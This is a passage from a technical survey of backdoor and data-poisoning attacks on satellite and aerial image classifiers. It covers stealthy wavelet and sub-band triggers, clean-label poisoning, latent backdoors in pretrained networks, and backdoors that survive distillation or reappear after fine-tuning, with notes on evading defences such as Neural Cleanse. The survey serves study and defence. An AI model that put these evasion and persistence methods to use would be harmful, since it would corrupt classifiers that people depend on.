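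The attack can still succeed with an even coarser trigger that has little pattern. After five rounds of the transform, the coarse part of a tile is roughly an 8 × 8 grid of soft blotches. On AID, this still gave an ASR of 96.5%, although clean accuracy fell to about 80%. After eight rounds, little is left of the trigger except a shift in the tile's average colour, and the ASR dropped to 44%. On UC Merced, the ASR was already down to 34% after five rounds. After ten, it was 19%, and about 15% of the clean tiles also received a wrong label.

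They also tried the reverse, blending only the fine details and keeping the coarse part. This preserved the colours but blurred the objects on the ground. With the Mixup trigger, clean accuracy fell to 74.5% and the ASR to 64.1%. With Mixcut, the ASR stayed at about 89%, the same as before. This is presumably because the strips keep the sharp details of the original images, whereas averaging ten images smooths most of them away.

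### Hiding a trigger in some of the bands

UC Merced and AID images have only the three bands of an ordinary photograph, while EuroSAT images have 13. Islam and colleagues used the extra bands for what they call a sub-band attack, which stamps the white square from their basic attack on only some of the bands. They wanted to know whether it matters if these are the bands the network relies on most.

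To find those bands, they first trained a clean network and then applied Score-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the areas in an image that support a given class. The last convolutional layer outputs a set of activation maps, each of which shows where in the tile one learned feature appears. Score-CAM enlarges each map to the size of the tile and multiplies the tile by it, which dims everything except the areas where the feature is strong. It then runs the dimmed tile through the network, and the score for the class of interest, here "River", becomes the weight of that map. The heat map combines all the maps:

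$$S^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th activation map, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence for the class remains.

Islam and colleagues did this once for each band, keeping that band and setting the other 12 to zero. They compared the 13 heat maps and used a threshold to separate important bands from less important ones. The six important bands for "River" were red, green, blue, red edge 2, red edge 3 and cirrus. The red edge bands lie just beyond visible red, where healthy plants start to reflect much more light. The seven less important bands were aerosol, red edge 1, near-infrared, red edge 4, water vapour and the two shortwave infrared bands.

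This ranking looks odd for water. Analysts commonly use near-infrared and shortwave infrared to find water because it appears very dark in them, yet the ranking puts all three bands in the less important group. The cirrus band, by contrast, usually shows little besides high clouds, because water vapour in the air absorbs nearly all the light from the ground at that wavelength. The test procedure may explain the ranking. A tile with 12 empty bands is unlike anything in the training data, so the heat maps may partly reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs. The network may also use a band mainly in combination with others, which testing each band alone would miss.

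The attack worked with either set of bands. When the square was in the six important bands, the ASR was 99% for the smallest size, 2 × 2 pixels, which changes only 24 of the 53,248 numbers in a EuroSAT tile. The ASR was 100% for the eight larger sizes, up to 10 × 10, and for all nine sizes when the square was in the seven less important bands. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 94%, compared with 93% for the clean network.

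Islam and colleagues had expected the less important bands to make poisoning easier, since they contain less information that could compete with the trigger. As with the all-band attack, the success rates are too close to 100% to show whether they were right.

It isn't surprising that the network needs only some of the bands, because a filter in the first layer has separate weights for each band and adds up the results. Suppose a trigger pixel raises the brightness by 1 in each band it alters, and the filter has a weight of 0.1 in every band. A trigger in all 13 bands then raises the filter's response by 1.3, and a trigger in six bands by 0.6. Training can make up the difference by increasing those six weights to about 0.22. The attacker therefore loses little by leaving the other bands unchanged, at least when the network has plenty of stamped tiles to learn from.

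### Why the choice of bands matters to a defender

A square placed only in the seven less important bands does not appear in a colour picture made from the red, green and blue bands. The important bands include red, green and blue, so a square placed in them is as white and visible as in the basic attack. Most of the automated defences were less effective against this visible version than against the one people cannot see.

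Several defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. Neural Cleanse, proposed by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make the network assign clean images to a given class. An unusually small mask suggests a backdoor. The method uses the same mask for every band, which suits a photograph with a patch in all three colours. If the attacker has altered only six of a satellite image's 13 bands, a mask that covers the trigger must also overwrite the other seven. The search then cannot reproduce the trigger exactly and may settle on a larger mask, which looks less suspicious.

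A trigger can also occupy far more combinations of bands in a 13-band image (8,191) than in a three-colour photograph (seven). A defender would not have to test each combination, because a search with a separate mask for each band could identify which bands matter, although it would have to fit 13 times as many mask values. The weakness comes from assuming that all bands can share one mask, which made sense for photographs, and a defence written for multispectral data could drop that assumption.

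Extra bands can also make a trigger easier to detect. Sentinel-2's aerosol, water vapour and cirrus bands are too coarse to capture a small, sharp-edged square, so a simple check for sharp edges could flag a trigger there. Both of Islam and colleagues' band groups include at least one of these bands. A careful attacker would avoid all three or blur the trigger to match the sensor's resolution.

### Matching the trigger to the terrain

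In *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) use what they call the "rich geological information" in the images to create triggers that merge with the background. They also apply a targeted adversarial perturbation to each poisoned image, a small calculated change that pushes a network towards a chosen class. Their abstract reports strong effectiveness and stealth on real-world datasets but gives no success rates, poisoning rates or dataset names, so the attack is hard to compare with WABA.

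A trigger that adapts to its surroundings varies from tile to tile, which could make it harder to learn. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) had trouble with a related design in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*. They attacked a classifier that decides whether a satellite image of Shanghai contains a building. They put patches in training images without buildings, avoiding images with water so that the placement would look realistic, and left the labels unchanged. In the test images, they put the patches on top of buildings, hoping that the classifier would miss the buildings.

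The attack mostly failed, and Lanier and colleagues call it "a very weak attack". They poisoned between 1% and 30% of the training images and tried two ways of generating the patch. In seven of the eight combinations of poisoning rate and patch method, accuracy on the patched images stayed between 96% and 101% of the baseline. The largest drop, to 89% of the baseline, came at the lowest poisoning rate. If the network had learned the trigger, more poisoned images should have made the attack stronger, so that drop may have little to do with a backdoor.

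They suggest three explanations. One is that backdoors work only on extremely accurate models, but Islam and colleagues' backdoor succeeded every time on So2Sat, even though the network often misclassified clean images. Another plausible explanation is that the patch varied too much between images. If so, this would be a problem for any trigger that adapts to the terrain.

The remaining explanation seems the strongest. Lanier and colleagues point out that the patch appeared only in images without buildings, so the network could ignore it and rely on whether buildings were present. In a BadNets attack, false labels force the network to use the square, but here every label was true and the patch added no information beyond the ordinary features. An attacker who cannot change labels therefore has to make those features less reliable, which adversarial perturbations can do. Hua and colleagues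 may use them for this purpose, or to move the images closer to the target class.

The most recent work on scene classifiers also uses adversarial optimisation. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) calculate an overlay under a strict limit on how much any pixel may change, so their trigger has a numerical bound on visibility, which WABA lacks. However, their attack enters through the pretrained network, without touching the victim's satellite data.

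### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation network labels every pixel instead of the whole tile, and small patches work poorly as triggers for this task. Abbasi and colleagues report low success rates for an early segmentation attack on ordinary images. Dräger and colleagues found the same on two sets of overhead images: Vaihingen, taken from an aircraft at 9 centimetres per pixel, and Zurich Summer, taken by a satellite at 62 centimetres. With a white square in the corner, the four networks they compared mislabelled 9% to 42% of the pixels, including ordinary errors. WABA with the Mixup trigger raised this to 85% to 90%, for instance by making the networks label water as railway. The networks' F1 score on clean images, which combines missed pixels and false alarms, fell by one to seven points with Mixup and by up to 24 points with Mixcut, the worse trigger here. The gap between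 the white square and Mixup makes sense because a segmentation network judges each pixel largely by its surroundings, and a square in the corner is far from most pixels, while an overlay reaches all of them.

Object detectors draw a box around each object and assign it a class, so an attacker has more to corrupt. *BadDet* (2022), a study of backdoors in object detection generally, defines four aims: making the detector find an object that is not there, changing the class of one object, changing the class of every object in the image, and making objects disappear. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OOBA*, add a fifth for overhead images, making the detector put the box in the wrong place. They poison the training data by shifting the boxes and, in some images, changing the class. The shifted boxes take in more background, which they argue helps the detector learn the trigger for tiny objects,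 such as a vehicle only a few pixels long. They tested the attack on the overhead-image datasets NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR and report that it outperformed earlier attacks, though the abstract gives no figures. As in attacks on classifiers, the attacker alters some images and their labels, but the trigger needs to be near whatever it is supposed to change.

### Which results depend on satellite data

Nothing in WABA's design requires satellite images. Its classification experiments used three-colour images, and an attacker could average ten ordinary photographs as easily as ten aerial scenes. Abbasi and colleagues describe faint overlays as a standard development in attacks on photographs. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes DUBA, an earlier attack from general image research that also uses a wavelet transform to embed its trigger. This kind of trigger may still be easier to overlook in overhead images,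 because haze and changes in lighting are common in them. Researchers could test this by showing people poisoned and clean examples of both overhead images and ordinary photographs and counting how often they spot the difference.

The trigger resembles haze, so thin cloud that shifts a tile's colours in much the same way might also set off the backdoor and alert the victim. Dräger and colleagues' tests would not reveal this, because they measured clean accuracy only on other images from the same datasets.

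The sub-band attack is arguably more specific to satellite images, because an ordinary photograph has no bands outside the visible range where a trigger could be hidden. But other systems with extra channels share the problem. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) attacks networks that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The risk comes from data that people rarely look at, and satellite images contain more of it than most images.

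The band ranking applies to one class, one dataset and one network, and nothing in the success rates suggests that it helped the attacker. Islam and colleagues compared the six important bands only with the other seven. They could test the ranking's value by also attacking many random sets of six bands, and by repeating all the attacks at a much lower poisoning rate. If the random sets worked just as well, an attacker could skip Score-CAM, and a defender would have no reason to watch some bands more closely than others.

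## Starting from a clean pretrained network

A clean pretrained network can still acquire a backdoor if an attacker has altered some of the satellite tiles used to train it for the new task. Networks have learned triggers this way in experiments on photographs, and very probably in experiments on overhead images too. It is unclear whether starting from a pretrained network makes the attack easier or harder than training from scratch, because the studies that come closest to comparing the two also changed several other things.

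### Ten altered tiles in UC Merced

Pretraining lets teams work with very small datasets, where a few altered images make up a large share of the data. Suppose an attacker stamps a white square on ten non-runway tiles from UC Merced and relabels them "runway". The class has 100 genuine tiles, so about 9% of the tiles labelled "runway" would carry the square. The ten tiles are about 0.5% of the whole dataset. To alter that percentage of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, the attacker would have to change about 240.

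The share of mislabelled tiles determines how much the false labels contribute to the total error that training reduces. But the network also has to learn to associate the square, rather than something else about those tiles, with "runway". If the team trains on a random half of the dataset, as Dräger and colleagues did, it will use only about five of the ten mislabelled tiles, and a network can fit five false labels by memorising the tiles without learning the square.

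Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. One backdoor attack on photographs succeeded 4% of the time with 200 altered images out of 20,000, and 92% of the time with 500 out of 50,000. So poisoning a large share of a small dataset does not necessarily give the attacker an advantage.

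Pretrained features might still let a network learn the trigger from fewer examples. An untrained network first has to learn a filter that responds to the square, whereas an ImageNet network already has filters for edges, corners and bright patches. If those filters respond strongly to the square, the new layers only have to connect them with "runway".

### What a classifier on frozen layers can learn

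The case for pretraining as a protection is strongest when the team freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a new final layer. Write $f(x)$ for the list of features that the frozen layers compute for tile $x$. The final layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$, and the poisoned tiles can influence only the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. Stamping the trigger on a tile changes its features by $\Delta f = f(x') - f(x)$, which raises the score of the target class $t$ relative to the true class $s$ by

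$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta f$$

If $\Delta f$ is zero, relabelling cannot create a backdoor. If it is nonzero and similar on every tile, the final layer can learn the trigger easily.

For example, ResNet-18 averages each of its 512 features over 64 positions in a UC Merced tile. Suppose the square raises 50 of those features by 8 at four positions, which raises their averages by 0.5. To get the forest tile from the earlier example classified as a runway, the square has to raise the runway score by 6.9 relative to the forest score. A difference of about 0.28 between the runway and forest weights on each of the 50 features is enough. If the square raises only one feature by the same amount, that feature's two weights have to differ by about 14, which is much less likely in ordinary training. Fine-tuning every layer removes this limit.

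When part of a network is frozen, how strongly the frozen features respond to the trigger is probably a better guide to its vulnerability than the number of weights left free to change. In this example, the final layer has 10,773 trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the network, but Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression learned a backdoor with even fewer because the trigger was so easy to see in the raw pixels. Brewer notes that two fully connected layers near the end of AlexNet hold about 89% of its parameters, so freezing only the convolutional layers leaves most of the network free to change. Yet AlexNet was the hardest network to backdoor when Abad and colleagues froze those layers.

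Extra parameters in the final layer can even work against the attacker. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per tile, and Dräger and colleagues' training set has only 1,050 tiles. With more features than tiles, a linear classifier can generally fit any set of labels, so it can fit each mislabelled tile using that tile's own details instead of the square. The training accuracy would then be perfect, but the square might have no effect on a new tile.

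### Why the labels matter

Another argument for pretraining is that a network with good features is less likely to rely on the attacker's trigger as a shortcut. This depends on whether the attacker changes the labels.

Standard training pushes up the score of the labelled class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives that class. If the network already recognises the classes well, a stamped runway tile with its correct label might get $p = 0.99$. The push is then proportional to only 0.01, so this tile does little to make the network use the square. A stamped forest tile relabelled "runway" might get $p = 0.001$, which makes the push proportional to 0.999. The better the network already recognises forests, the more strongly the false label pushes it to use the square.

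An untrained network gives each of UC Merced's 21 classes a probability of about 0.05, so the push is about 0.95 in both cases. Good features therefore weaken the trigger's pull when the labels are correct, but not when they are false. A pretrained network's new final layer also starts with random weights, so this difference appears only once the layer has begun to learn the classes, which should not take long with good features.

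### What the satellite studies used

None of the three main studies of patch triggers on overhead images clearly shows which starting weights matter. Brewer built the road-quality model by transfer learning and describes the poisoning experiments as a test of "this and related models", which suggests that those networks were also pretrained.

Dräger and colleagues do not say which weights their classifiers started from, but their results strongly suggest pretraining. Their clean ResNet-18 reached 95.7% accuracy on UC Merced after only about 255 weight updates, and DenseNet-121 reached 98.0%. A ResNet-18 that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained from scratch on 2,500 small photographs reached only 59.7%, despite far more training. IARAI, the institute where Dräger's team worked, also released code for the study and asks users to download pretrained weights for some of the segmentation networks.

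Islam and colleagues probably trained their network from scratch. It is a small network with four convolutional layers and has no standard ImageNet version. ImageNet weights are also made for images with three bands, whereas EuroSAT images have 13.

If these inferences are right, the white square always worked on networks trained from scratch and often failed on pretrained networks. Pretraining alone cannot explain the square's poor results on UC Merced, however, because the same square almost always succeeded on AID, where Dräger and colleagues presumably used the same starting weights. Pretraining might still raise the number of stamped tiles that an attacker needs.

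No satellite study appears to have trained networks on the same poisoned tiles from both random and ImageNet weights. A fair test would train one network design in three ways: from random weights, from ImageNet weights with every layer trainable, and from ImageNet weights with only the last layer trainable.

The choice of dataset would matter when comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. *Do we still need ImageNet pre-training in remote sensing scene classification?* (2021) found that fine-tuning an ImageNet network gave higher clean accuracy than training from scratch on every remote-sensing dataset it tested. The difference was very small on PatternNet, RSI-CB and two versions of MLRSNet, and about 2% on RESISC45. On any of these datasets, the two networks would make a similar number of ordinary mistakes, so a difference in attack success rate would be easier to attribute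 to the backdoor. On UC Merced, a network trained from scratch would probably make many more mistakes, some of which would count as successes for the attacker.

The team would also have to train each network until its clean accuracy levelled off, because a pretrained network reaches that point much sooner. It should test the same range of step sizes in all three cases, since fine-tuning often uses smaller steps, which could make a network learn a trigger more slowly whatever its starting weights. It should also vary the number of stamped tiles separately from their share of the dataset.

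### Relabelled photographs

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* reports the experiments on photographs that come closest to a satellite team's usual practice. Truong, Jones and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it on poisoned photographs, and they do not mention freezing any layers. They replaced 10% of the images in the target class with stamped and relabelled images from the other classes. For a set of about 4,000 flower photographs in five classes, they report that this came to 67 to 98 stamped images, or around 2% of the set.

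With a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate on the flowers was 75% for ResNet-50, 65% for NasNet and 33% for its smaller version, NasNet-Mobile. On CIFAR-10, the rates for the same networks were 74%, 74% and 67%. A network pretrained on clean ImageNet images can therefore still learn a trigger from relabelled images. But the experiment included no networks trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether pretraining helped or hindered the attack.

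This result should carry over fairly well to overhead images. The square was 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel flower photograph, nearly the same proportion as the 25-pixel square in a 256-pixel UC Merced tile. The attacker had more stamped images per label change than in Dräger and colleagues' UC Merced experiment, which may explain the higher success rate on flowers.

The experiments suggest another reason why Brewer and colleagues' attack may have failed for some combinations of classes. Truong and colleagues compared stamping images from a single class with stamping the same number drawn from all the other classes. For ResNet-50 on flowers, the attack success rate was 54% with a single source class and 72% with several. For NasNet, it was 37% and 71%. They suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image that all have the same label. However, the test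 images seem to have come from every class except the target, so part of the gap may arise because the single-class version was tested on classes that the attacker had never stamped.

Faint stripes across the whole image had a success rate of 63% to 90% on CIFAR-10 but only 14% to 24% on flowers, where the square did much better. On CIFAR-10, the stripes were still extremely effective on NasNet when the attacker replaced only 2% of the target class, or roughly 60 images. Dräger and colleagues' overlays also beat the square when few tiles were stamped, but the flower results show that whole-image triggers don't always beat it on pretrained networks.

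The best evidence on frozen layers and false labels comes from Abad and colleagues, who found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoning rate. This fits the account of frozen features above. A larger patch increases $\Delta f$, whereas more stamped images only give the final layer more chances to learn from a $\Delta f$ that may be too small. Even a square of 2 × 2 pixels always worked in Islam and colleagues' attack, but those networks could adjust every filter.

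Freezing an ImageNet network's filters could make a white square harder to learn on overhead images than on photographs. If the frozen filters respond similarly to the square and to a pale roof, the network cannot learn to tell them apart. No experiment has tested this.

The effect of freezing pretrained layers depends on which spectral bands the network uses. If a team uses an unchanged ImageNet network on only the red, green and blue bands, a trigger hidden entirely in the other bands cannot affect it, because the network never receives those bands. To use all 13 bands, the team has to replace or extend the first layer and will usually train the new weights. The network can then learn to detect the trigger in its first layer, even if the team freezes every layer between the first and the final classifier. Experiments with frozen layers on three-colour photographs therefore provide little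 evidence about networks adapted in this way.

### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who leaves the labels alone is harder to catch by inspection. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks of this kind.

In the clean-label attack, the attacker takes images that already belong to the target class, adds a small perturbation that makes their ordinary features less reliable, and then adds the patch. In the hidden trigger attack, the attacker slightly adjusts each target-class image until a chosen network gives it nearly the same features as a patched image from another class. The training images themselves contain no patch. A classifier that learns to assign those features to the target class may later assign a patched image to that class too.

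The original clean-label experiment trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10. The original hidden trigger experiment retrained only the last layer of an AlexNet variant already trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced both, then changed parts of each set-up. The success rates below are the share of 100 trials in which the attack worked.

| Change to the original set-up | Clean-label attack | Hidden trigger attack |
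|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Limit of 8 brightness levels (out of 255) on each pixel change | 10% | 59% |
| Normalisation, random crops and flips, with a standard optimiser | 1% | 11% |
| Frozen features from CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs | 2% | 25% |

The clean-label attack succeeds 86% of the time when the classifier is trained from scratch and 2% when it is trained on frozen features (last row). The drop fits the argument that good features weaken the influence of a correctly labelled trigger, but freezing may not be the only cause, because the researchers also changed the network on which they calculated the perturbations. The attack is also fragile in general, since ordinary crops and flips reduced its success just as much.

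The hidden trigger attack used frozen features in both the original set-up and the last row. The drop from 69% to 25% suggests that the attack benefited from a network that had already seen the photographs. A satellite team that starts from ImageNet weights is closer to the situation in the last row. In the original set-up, success also fell sharply with smaller patches, from 69% at 8 × 8 pixels to 33% at 5 × 5 and 20% at 3 × 3.

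Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tested all the attacks under the same conditions. In one version, they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network pretrained on CIFAR-100, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs. In another, they trained whole networks from scratch on 50,000 photographs. The attacker altered 1% of the photographs in each version, which was 25 in the first and 500 in the second.

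With frozen features, the clean-label attack succeeded in 5% of trials and the hidden trigger attack in 10%, when the attacker knew the victim's network. With training from scratch, the figures were 1% and 2.7%. This is the opposite of the pattern in the table's last row, but ordinary classification errors may explain much of the difference. A clean ResNet-18 that used frozen features and 2,500 photographs classified only 80.4% of test images correctly, so it would put about 2% of images in any particular wrong class. A clean ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the full dataset was about 95% accurate, so the equivalent figure is about 0.6%. The clean-label results are too close to these error rates to show which training method is more vulnerable. The hidden trigger attack probably did work occasionally with frozen features.

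The same benchmark included a training set of 1,000 photographs, ten of them altered, which is about half the size of UC Merced. The clean-label attack succeeded in 2% of trials and the hidden trigger attack in 6%. These low rates are somewhat reassuring about correctly labelled poison in small satellite datasets, as is the fact that teams are likely to flip and rotate their tiles. The results do not apply to relabelled images, and newer attacks may succeed more often.

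### Perturbations made on public networks

A pretrained network creates a further risk because anyone can download and study it. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, used public ImageNet networks to attack satellite classifiers without altering or accessing the classifiers' training data.

The researchers picked one neuron, which corresponds to one of the features in $f(x)$, and searched for a faint pattern that would raise its value to ten standard deviations above its average. They allowed no pixel to change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The search used only 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They then added the pattern to test tiles from UC Merced and AID. A stronger version of the attack targeted 12 neurons whose values tended to vary together.

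The attacked models were copies of the same ImageNet networks. Bai and colleagues had retrained only the last layer of each ResNet and the last three layers of each VGG network on satellite tiles, leaving the other layers frozen. On UC Merced, the single-neuron attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.2% to 18.3%, and the 12-neuron attack reduced it to 11.5%. VGG-11 was the most resistant, but its accuracy still fell from 90.8% to 28.3% under the stronger attack.

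The attack transfers because the victim's frozen layers are identical to the public ones. The pattern therefore causes the same feature change $\Delta f$ on a given tile in both networks. The victim's new final layer then receives feature values that did not occur in its training.

Bai and colleagues also tested the patterns on networks of a different design from the one used in the search. The 12-neuron attack was weaker on these networks but still cut accuracy on UC Merced to between 33% and 73%, so shared weights are only part of the explanation. Networks with different weights can learn similar features, especially from the same photographs, and a pattern strong enough to disrupt one may disrupt another.

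These are adversarial examples, not backdoors, because the victim models were trained on clean, correctly labelled tiles. Bai and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, which counts any wrong label, whereas a backdoor attacker usually wants a particular one. They tested no models trained from scratch, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining makes satellite classifiers more vulnerable even to adversarial examples.

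The result shows that a faint pattern can cause a large $\Delta f$ in frozen ImageNet features on overhead images, so freezing does not guarantee that a network will ignore a subtle trigger. It does not show whether a few poisoned tiles could train the final layer to associate such a pattern with a chosen class. Testing that would require an experiment with poisoned training data.

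## When the pretrained network itself carries the backdoor

A team can check every satellite tile and label and still end up with a backdoored classifier if the pretrained network it downloaded already contained a backdoor. Experiments on traffic signs, faces and other everyday images show that such a backdoor can survive further training that leaves most of the downloaded layers unchanged. Fine-tuning every layer removes many of these backdoors, but those planted by one recent attack often survive, including on overhead images.

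### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise three classes of American traffic sign and giving it a backdoor triggered by a sticker on the sign. They then adapted the network to five classes of Swedish sign, as a victim would. They kept the convolutional layers and trained three new fully connected layers, which turn features into a label, on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they adapted an American network with no backdoor in the same way.

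| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weakened form. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost 22 points and the clean one only 5. On warning signs, even the clean network lost 17 points, so most of the damage there may come from the sticker hiding part of the sign. The backdoored network was more accurate than the clean one on signs without the trigger, so a victim who compared them on those signs would have preferred it.

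To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues identified the neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They multiplied these neurons' input weights by up to 100 before the victim received the network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs was about 25 points lower than with a network without the backdoor. Factors above 50 gave the attacker no further benefit, because clean accuracy kept falling while the gap between clean and triggered accuracy stayed at 28 or 29 points.

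### Why retraining can leave a backdoor in place

The victim's convolutional layers were the attacker's, so the trigger-detecting neurons still fired in the Swedish network, as Gu and colleagues confirmed. It is less obvious why the new layers did not learn to ignore them. The answer probably lies in how training changes a weight $v$ that connects one neuron to the next layer:

$$\Delta v = -\eta\, e\, a$$

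Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $e$ is the error signal at the other end of the connection and $\eta$ is the step size. If the neuron is inactive on every clean image, $a$ is zero throughout training and $v$ keeps its initial random value. When the trigger appears, the neuron activates and disturbs the scores through these random weights. This would cause extra mistakes without steering them towards a particular label, but Gu and colleagues aimed only to cause extra mistakes. The neurons were probably not completely inactive on clean signs, because strengthening them also reduced clean accuracy.

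Fine-tuning all the layers may also leave a silent neuron's own weights unchanged, since most networks pass no error signal back through a neuron whose output is zero. But the earlier layers that feed the neuron also process ordinary images, so fine-tuning changes them, and the trigger may stop producing the pattern the neuron responds to. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which gradually weakens connections that clean images never use. A backdoor should therefore fade more when the team trains for longer, takes larger steps or moves to very different images.

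### Tying the trigger to features

Forcing a particular label is harder for an attacker, because the victim replaces the final layer and the downloaded network may not include the target class. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) reports that transfer learning completely disrupted ordinary triggers. This is consistent with the traffic-sign result, because any wrong answer counted as a success there.

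Yao and colleagues had proposed a way round the problem in 2019, the latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to the features of a class instead of its label. Suppose a publisher expects users to add a "runway" class. The publisher adjusts the network so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a real runway, then restores the original final layer. The released network has no runway label, so a search through its labels will not find the backdoor. In the earlier notation, where $f(x)$ is the list of features for an image, the attack aims for

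$$f(x') \approx f(x_{\text{runway}})$$

Any classifier the victim trains on these features will give both images nearly the same scores. The backdoor therefore takes effect once the classifier learns to recognise real runways.

Yao's tests covered handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, but no satellite images. In the iris test, the attacker started from a face-recognition network and had only three images of the target person's iris. The attack depends on the victim freezing the layers that hold the trigger, and Yao notes that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer. Fine-tuning several layers was the only one of Yao's four defences that disrupted the backdoor, though it may reduce accuracy on clean images. Jin and colleagues cite a result in which the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer.

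Later attacks applied the same idea to encoders, pretrained networks that output features instead of labels. Many encoders use contrastive learning, which trains the network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first showing that poisoned data can plant a backdoor during this training, and describes BadEncoder, which changes the encoder's weights directly. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) concludes that backdoors in the feature space can persist across later tasks and fine-tuning strategies. Whether they do depends heavily on how much of the network the victim retrains, as the collapse of the latent backdoor shows.

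### Surviving distillation

Some teams use the downloaded network only as a "teacher" and train a smaller "student" network to copy its outputs, a process known as distillation. If the team uses only clean images, the student's training never includes the teacher's response to the trigger, so researchers have often treated distillation as a way to remove backdoors.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that distillation works only against some triggers. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and distilled it into a ResNet-18. The BadNets patch's attack success rate fell from 99.1% in the teacher to 0.1% in the student. The rates for a blended overlay, a warping attack and a fake reflection also fell below 1%.

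The paper's own method, DAR, uses a pattern that ordinary images already contain. In one version this is a common appearance of the 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, and in the other it is a common distribution of broad light and dark areas. The attacker relabels the training images that have the pattern, without changing any pixels, and at test time imposes the pattern on other images. Because clean images also contain the pattern, ordinary distillation passes the backdoor from the teacher to the student. The two versions reached an ASR of 96.2% and 96.7% in the student. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a smaller student, they reached 94.8% and 99.0%. The 94.8% result is lower than the "above 96%" stated in the abstract.

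The internal measurements fit the silent-neuron explanation. Lee and colleagues identified the four channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) that contributed most to each backdoor and ranked them by their contribution on clean images. The warping attack's channels were around the 1st percentile and the BadNets patch's around the 20th. For the corner version of DAR, they were around the 79th percentile in the teacher. Clean images keep these channels active, so the student can learn to copy them.

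Fine-tuning the backdoored ImageNet networks on 1% of the data gave mixed results. On ResNet-50, it cut the ASR of the BadNets patch to 0.7% but left that of the blended overlay at 99.9%. The version of DAR that uses broad light and dark areas kept an ASR of 99.8% on ResNet-50 but fell to 3.0% on ResNet-18. In the two cases where fine-tuning worked, clean accuracy also dropped, by 24 points for the BadNets network and by 13 points for the ResNet-18 network with the DAR backdoor.

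None of these experiments used satellite images, so it remains unclear whether the backdoor would survive distillation on satellite tiles. DAR disappeared completely when the distillation images came from 50 ImageNet classes that excluded the target class. But it survived distillation on synthetic computer graphics, even though that student classified only about 15% of clean images correctly.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

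Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide is the only attack of this kind tested on overhead images. The victim downloads what looks like an ordinary ImageNet network and fine-tunes all of it on clean data. The attacker has to guess the task and the target class well enough to collect similar images.

The attacker first simulates the victim's fine-tuning several times and searches for a faint overlay that works on all the resulting networks. The overlay changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Next, the attacker trains the network on both the expected task and the backdoor. Finally, the attacker trains it to suppress the target class when the overlay is present. Fine-tuning on clean data reactivates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how this happens.

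The first test of the attack used RESISC45, a remote-sensing dataset with 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The attacker and the victim had different images from the same dataset. After clean fine-tuning, ResNet-50 classified 92.9% of clean tiles correctly and gave the label "parking lot" to 87% of the tiles with the overlay. Before fine-tuning, it gave that label to 0.01% of the tiles with the overlay, but it also classified only 2% of clean tiles correctly, which is no better than guessing. The 0.01% figure is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was well hidden.

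In a harder test, the attacker had only RESISC45 images and the victim fine-tuned on UC Merced. Besides ResNet-50, the test included a CLIP network, trained on captioned images and then on labelled ImageNet photographs, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. The strict attack success rate (ASR) excludes real parking lots and counts a tile as a success only if the overlay changed its label to "parking lot".

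| Pretrained network | Clean accuracy on UC Merced | ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

The result varies between runs. These figures are averages of five runs, and a set of ten runs with ResNet-50 gave an average ASR of 86%, plus or minus 14 points. The attack still did far better than earlier ones. On the same ResNet-50 test, the best earlier attack had a strict ASR of 18%, and the latent backdoor had 0.1%.

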